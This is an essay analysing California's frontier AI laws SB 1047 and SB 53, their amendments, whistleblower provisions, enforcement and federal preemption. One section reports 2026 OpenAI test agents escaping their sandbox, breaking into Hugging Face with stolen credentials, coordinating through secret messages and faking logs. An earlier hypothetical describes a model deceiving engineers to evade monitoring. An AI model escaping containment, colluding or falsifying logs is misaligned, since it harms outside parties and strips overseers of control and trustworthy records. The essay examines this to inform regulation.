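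Woodside worked on the bill for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of its three co-sponsors. He and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another co-sponsor, later talked to the Precision-Guided Podcast about meeting legislators and industry experts and amending the bill in response to feedback.

Under the March 2024 version of SB 1047, a developer could avoid most of the safeguards by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in its model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The June version dropped this exemption, added the $100 million floor, and required audits by state-accredited auditors starting in 2028.

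### The objections and the veto

Some of the fiercest arguments were about open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download a model and modify it. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The Assembly committee replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models a developer still controlled, so downloaded models wouldn't contain a kill switch.

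That answers the worry about shutdown. A harder problem is that the June version also required reasonable safeguards against critical harm from modified copies, and a developer can do little to control how others use weights it has published. A supporter could answer that a model shouldn't be published at all if a few cheap modifications would make it give advice on weapons. In a 2023 paper, Woodside, Hendrycks and Mazeika had called for something similar, evidence of minimal catastrophic risk before any open release. So the bill probably would have discouraged some open releases, and the two sides disagreed about whether that was acceptable.

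The committee responded to concerns about start-ups by pointing out that very few of them spend $100 million on training one model. It added that the required risk assessments broadly matched what the large developers already claimed to do. This response is convincing about direct costs, but start-ups that build on open models could still be harmed if large companies stopped publishing them.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, even if no one used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI's abilities were developing. But he agreed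 with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he thought the state might have to act without Congress.

The first complaint implies that SB 1047 covered too little, and the second that it covered too much. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued against regulating uses instead. If companies may develop dangerous systems unsafely, he said, the state cannot enforce rules about what users then do with them. That is a good reply for general-purpose models, because the same model might draft emails for one customer and help another make a pathogen.

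Newsom's objection that the bill overlooked small models was better founded. As training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to build a dangerous model. SB 1047 would have let state officials revise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum training cost. The bill therefore would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train.

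### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

Li and her colleagues started from the fact that developers know the most about their own models' dangers. Tobacco companies had hidden their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, and the report proposed making AI developers' knowledge of dangers available to policymakers and outside experts. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that quotes the report at length, describes the other recommendations. Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to. Whistleblower protection might extend to conduct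 that breaks a company's safety policy but no law. Computing power, as a measure of size, works best as a simple first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look, and the state should be able to replace it with another measure.

Under SB 1047, somebody would have had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, which is very hard when the evidence is thin. SB 53's focus on disclosure changed what legislators had to agree on. Disclosure is useful even to people who expect the risks to turn out small, because it produces some of the missing evidence.

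Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report in July 2025. Woodside was by then at the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill. In a press release from Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, he said the report "underscored the growing consensus" that the largest developers should be open about their safety practices, and that SB 53 would provide "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure".

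The Secure AI Project made a longer case for SB 53 in a coalition letter, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reprints. The organisation summed up the report's approach as "trust but verify" and acknowledged that the report endorsed no particular bill. But it argued that SB 53 carried out four of the report's recommendations: published safety protocols, published risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The bill set no technical standards, and the organisation described its burdens as minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily.

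Even if that is true, SB 53 adds a means of enforcement. A company can quietly abandon a voluntary promise, but under SB 53 the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own published rules.

Verification was the harder part. Li and her colleagues had argued that disclosure isn't enough without independent assessment, so in July the Assembly committee added yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee reasoned that the public shouldn't expect developers to assess themselves, just as a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams.

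### What SB 53 requires

As enacted, SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

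- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that is already public in much the same form. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

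Suppose a company called Alder has $2 billion in revenue. It trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and then uses another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The law counts both, so the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and Alder has a frontier model.

Alder must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how Alder decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using the model inside the company. Alder sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

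By the day it releases the model, Alder must publish a report giving the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on them, and other basic facts. As a large developer, it must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Alder must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

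SB 53 does not directly stop Alder from releasing a model that its own staff consider dangerous. But if Alder's framework promises not to release such a model, releasing it breaks the law. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. The July draft addressed this by requiring auditors to point out any passage too unclear for them to tell whether the company had complied.

Now suppose that on 1 March, Alder's engineers discover that the model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this. If the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, it is a "critical safety incident", and Alder must report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Alder must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

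The other kinds of critical safety incident all involve actual harm. If thieves copied Alder's weights, for instance, Alder would have to report the theft only once it had led to death or injury. That is a strange threshold, because by then it's too late to stop the thieves from making more copies.

If Alder fails to report the incident, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of Alder's revenue. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty applies only to large developers.

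### The September amendments and the vote

SB 53 became much less demanding in its last weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second analysis from September, lists the changes made by the amendments of 5 September. They removed the audit requirement and the whistleblower protection for contractors. The attorney general lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology would instead send the legislature recommendations each year. The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of internal use, and several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused harm.

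The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but in the July draft the higher limit applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time. A first violation of that kind already had a limit of $1 million, and an unknowing violation that caused no harm had a limit of $10,000. The final law sets a single limit of $1 million and ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so some lesser violations could in principle bring larger penalties than under the draft.

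At a hearing that month, Wiener said the amendments came out of intensive work with stakeholders and Newsom's administration, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Encode's witness said the same, adding that the amendments had also introduced the basic duties for smaller frontier developers. Anthropic sent a lobbyist to support the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet thanked Wiener for his work but still wanted changes. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

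| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Models over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Illegal only if it breaks the developer's own framework |
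| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No duty |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing; 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't fully explain why he signed SB 53. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, adds a revenue threshold that exempts smaller developers from most duties, and its requirements depend no more on how people use a model. The objection that SB 1047 overlooked small, dangerous models therefore applies to SB 53 too. Regulation by size probably wasn't the deciding factor, or at least it bothered Newsom less when the duties were lighter.

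Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also had no ban on release, no shutdown duty and no new regulator. It didn't make developers liable for the harms their models cause, a point Wiener stressed when he announced the July amendments, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom also now had a report from his own experts and a text that his staff had helped negotiate. Since the content and the process changed together, it's hard to tell which mattered more. The sponsors got a law by giving up most of the provisions that would have let the state stop a developer, while keeping most of those that would let the public find out what developers were doing.

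### The whistleblower dispute

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to silence or punish "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made a report on the investigation every month. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove it would have done the same thing anyway.

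But the whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts covered all employees, contractors and board members. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes several early supporters who were unhappy about the change. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in the technology industry, called it concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger was large enough to count.

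Companies, by contrast, feared for their trade secrets and reputations and worried that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might abuse the protection, according to Gandhi, speaking for Encode. The Chamber of Progress, an industry association, had objected that an earlier draft's vague definition of catastrophic risk left whistleblowers too much room for interpretation.

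The final law protects disclosures to officials and inside the company, but not to newspapers, and it exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. These limits reduce the risk that trade secrets will become public, and they would have done so even if the law had covered more employees. The trade-secret argument is therefore a fairly weak reason for covering so few.

The critics also overstate part of their case. Under SB 53, covered employees may report a danger before it causes harm, and they need only reasonable cause to believe in it, not proof. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law generally protects employees only after harm has happened, apart from predictions of a catastrophe. It seems to have applied the definition of a critical safety incident, which usually does require harm, to the question of what employees may report. In the statute, that definition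 helps determine who is covered. Wiener was therefore right when he told the newspaper that the protection applies before or after the harm. However, the danger must involve a very large disaster, so this clause doesn't protect an employee who foresees ten deaths.

Wiener also called it a bold new step to protect people who report unsafe practices that may be legal. The newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect such people, including contractors.

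Engineers outside the safety teams have some protection. An older California law, which SB 53 leaves in force, forbids employers to punish any employee for reporting a legal violation. Because a large developer now has a legal duty to follow its own safety framework, any of its employees can report a breach of the framework under that older law. This closes part of the gap that Li and her colleagues had identified, where a company breaks its own safety policy without doing anything illegal. The older law doesn't help an engineer who sees a danger that the framework doesn't cover. The protections in both laws are also limited to employees, which leaves out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

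## How have SB 53 and similar state laws fared?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and California officials said the break-in fell below the law's threshold for reporting to the state.

### The Hugging Face break-in

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research computers until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have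 the answers to their test, and broke in with the help of stolen credentials.

The agents had been leaving one another secret messages on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The research non-profit METR found that agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own test. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

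At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident clearly doesn't fit the hack. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is the sort of conduct the law is meant to cover, but the harm would have to be catastrophic in scale.

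It is harder to tell whether the clause on deception applies. It doesn't require an injury, and agents that fake their logs seem to be deceiving their developer to get around monitoring. The clause excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and nobody had asked the agents to hide anything from OpenAI. The state has a better argument in the requirement that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk, but 700 agents attacking a company that nobody told them to attack is some evidence of such a risk.

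In July, Senator Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though he didn't consider the work finished. In September, he told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. He is probably right. Under SB 1047, a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, would have been a reportable incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

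A report to the state would not have stopped the attack, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly within days of Hugging Face anyway. A lower reporting threshold might have helped more in the preceding weeks, by warning officials about some of the earlier failures. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. It later told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside had recommended studying near misses to catch problems early, but a law that requires reports only after death or injury misses most of them.

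### A lawsuit under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about how carefully it ran its experiments. Bonta wants a court to fine OpenAI $2,500 per violation and order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

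OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

SB 53 allows much larger fines, but it doesn't let the attorney general make a company test its models differently. Nuisance law does, if Bonta can persuade a judge that careless testing is a nuisance. This gives some support to the view that existing law can deal with dangerous AI. But the suit came four months after the attack, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation, so general law is a slow way to find out what happened.

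### Is disclosure enough?

It's hard to know how well companies are following SB 53. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying," Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing. The risk summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, and the office won't start publishing anonymized summaries of incident reports until 2027.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The paper points out that the law binds companies to their own commitments but includes no systematic way to check whether they keep them. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper also quotes Newsom's judgement that the bill "does a little, not enough".

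The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what happens without mandatory audits. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to examining 18 days of activity, starting on 26 June, well after the first warning signs. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. They still found a good deal, but an auditor with a legal mandate could have asked what OpenAI knew in May, which the public most needed to learn.

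A second criticism is that SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. SB 53 allows this as long as a large developer publishes the weaker framework and explains the change.

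Defenders of the law reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good minimum standards. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

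*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, makes the fullest version of this argument. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. How well it does so will depend on choices the state makes now, including which companies it covers, how much detail it expects in a framework, and how officials sort through incident reports. One of the guide's writers, Cuéllar, co-led the working group behind SB 53's approach and has since joined Anthropic, so the guide isn't an outsider's assessment.

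Singer and colleagues are right about the dilemma, but their argument works only if the evidence reaches the state. In the most important case so far, the evidence came from Hugging Face, OpenAI, the outside researchers and Bonta's investigators rather than through SB 53. The guide concedes that California must get enough information about serious incidents and build its capacity for outside evaluation. Those are large concessions, because a "trust but verify" approach depends mostly on incident reports and independent checks for its verification.

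### California's next steps

Legislators began with independent audits of AI, and Newsom had signed bills on them by mid-September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. The two main bills were SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan. They aim to set standards for independent assessments of AI systems, according to Webster (2026) in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required AI auditors to keep most client information confidential but barred them from stopping employees from taking concerns to the attorney general, according to an analysis for the California Senate.

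Wiener gave up compulsory audits and a shutdown duty to get SB 53 signed. A little over a year later, on 7 December, the first day of the new session, legislators introduced bills that would go further than SB 53 and include both requirements. One of McNerney's bills would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously, and another would temporarily halt work on AI that improves itself. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package would also require emergency shutdown plans. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the Assure Act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

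The Secure AI Project, Encode and Attorney General Bonta are sponsoring a different bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced with Bonta, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes it as an attempt to enact "speed limits" for AI. The bill would require the largest developers to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety and how much for making models more capable, and independent evaluators would check the figures. It would also cap the share of computing power that goes to recursive self-improvement, and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others.

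Leonie Kessler, a policy director at the Project, called the bill one of the strongest AI safety measures in the country. This is the organisation's position, but it fits Woodside's view in 2022 that human slowness was holding back a runaway, since the waiting period would preserve some of that slowness by law.

It is unclear how strict the bill is. The same newspaper's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) says the Office of Emergency Services could impose limits only after a finding that AI was advancing dangerously fast. Its earlier story describes caps that the office would review every quarter, but doesn't mention this condition. Companies would have to argue for more room if caps applied from the start, whereas requiring a finding would leave the state to show danger, which has always been hard because the evidence is thin.

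A cap on a *share* of computing power also lets self-improvement research grow as a company adds chips. If the limit is 10%, a company with 100,000 chips may use 10,000 of them for self-improvement. If it expands to 300,000 chips, it may use 30,000. Regular reviews could correct for this only if the office keeps lowering the percentage.

The monthly reports are subject to the old problem of capabilities externalities, in which safety research also makes AI more capable. A company that wanted to look responsible could count training on human preferences as safety research, although it's largely capabilities research by Hendrycks and Woodside's standard. The independent evaluators would need a rule for such cases, which may be harder to agree on than a method for counting chips.

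Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any of these bills.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

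| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
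| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Oversight | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | No new office | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The legislatures of California and New York were both willing to ban the release of dangerous models, but each governor signed a bill only after the ban was removed. In California, this took a veto and a second bill. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and gained a specialised office, which could matter more than the deadline if it has enough expert staff. The deadline is useful only if an event counts as an incident. It also forces companies to report before they fully understand what went wrong, though the state can ask for a fuller account later.

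Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. According to AEI, it shares the main parts of the California and New York laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53's sponsors, including the Secure AI Project, had to give up a lot to pass it, but Singer and colleagues credit it with inspiring the frameworks in both New York and Illinois.

### Preemption

Congress could preempt SB 53 and similar state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. SB 53 sets a ceiling for California's cities and counties, which can't add their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

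In 2025, Republicans in Congress made the first big attempt at preemption by putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their budget bill. Bonta and attorneys general from other states urged senators to remove it (Hayek, 2025, *California AG Urges Senate Not to Override State AI Regulations*). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In November supporters of preemption tried again with the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected that states must be free to protect their residents, especially children (California Attorney General, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). Congress left the provision out.

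President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 to put indirect pressure on states, since a president can't repeal a state law. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. California continued to apply SB 53.

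In June 2026 members of the House drafted a three-year freeze on state AI laws. That is much shorter than ten years, but still a long time in AI. By September, when Mission Local surveyed the response to the Hugging Face attack, the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

The case for a single national rule is serious. Companies sell the same models in every state, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislators. The federal government also knows far more than any state about weapons and foreign hackers. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, told Mission Local after the attack that he didn't regret opposing SB 1047, because "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level". He wants a federal AI safety institute with power over reinforcement learning.

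A patchwork of state laws is less of a problem here than in most industries, because only a few very large companies have the main duties and the three states' laws are similar. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline too. MultiState suggested in October 2025 that aligned laws in California and New York might also better withstand a federal challenge. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, so companies needn't report the same incident twice if Congress passes such a law.

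The argument for regulating AI nationally rather than state by state is stronger against the "speed limits" bill. Several states can require disclosure without conflicting, but if one state caps research, companies may move the research elsewhere, and developers outside its jurisdiction may pull ahead. Anyone worried about an AI race has a reason to want such limits set nationally, and preferably by international agreement.

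Supporters of state action can accept most of this and still point out that Congress hasn't passed a law. Bonta said he was "not holding [his] breath" for Congress to pass anything like Becker's bill. Singer and colleagues add that California's experience can give federal legislators evidence to work from. People can also want federal rules while working on state ones. Woodside asked Congress to make safety reporting a legal duty in February 2024, before he worked on either California bill.

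The contents of a federal law matter more than whether one exists. ARI opposes making SB 53 the national standard because it considers the law too weak, and its objection is strongest if that standard is a ceiling that states can't exceed. If Congress had copied SB 53 as a ceiling in 2025, its definition of an incident, which didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, would have applied nationwide, and no state could have fixed it. A federal floor would let states fix such gaps, but it wouldn't give companies the single set of rules they want.
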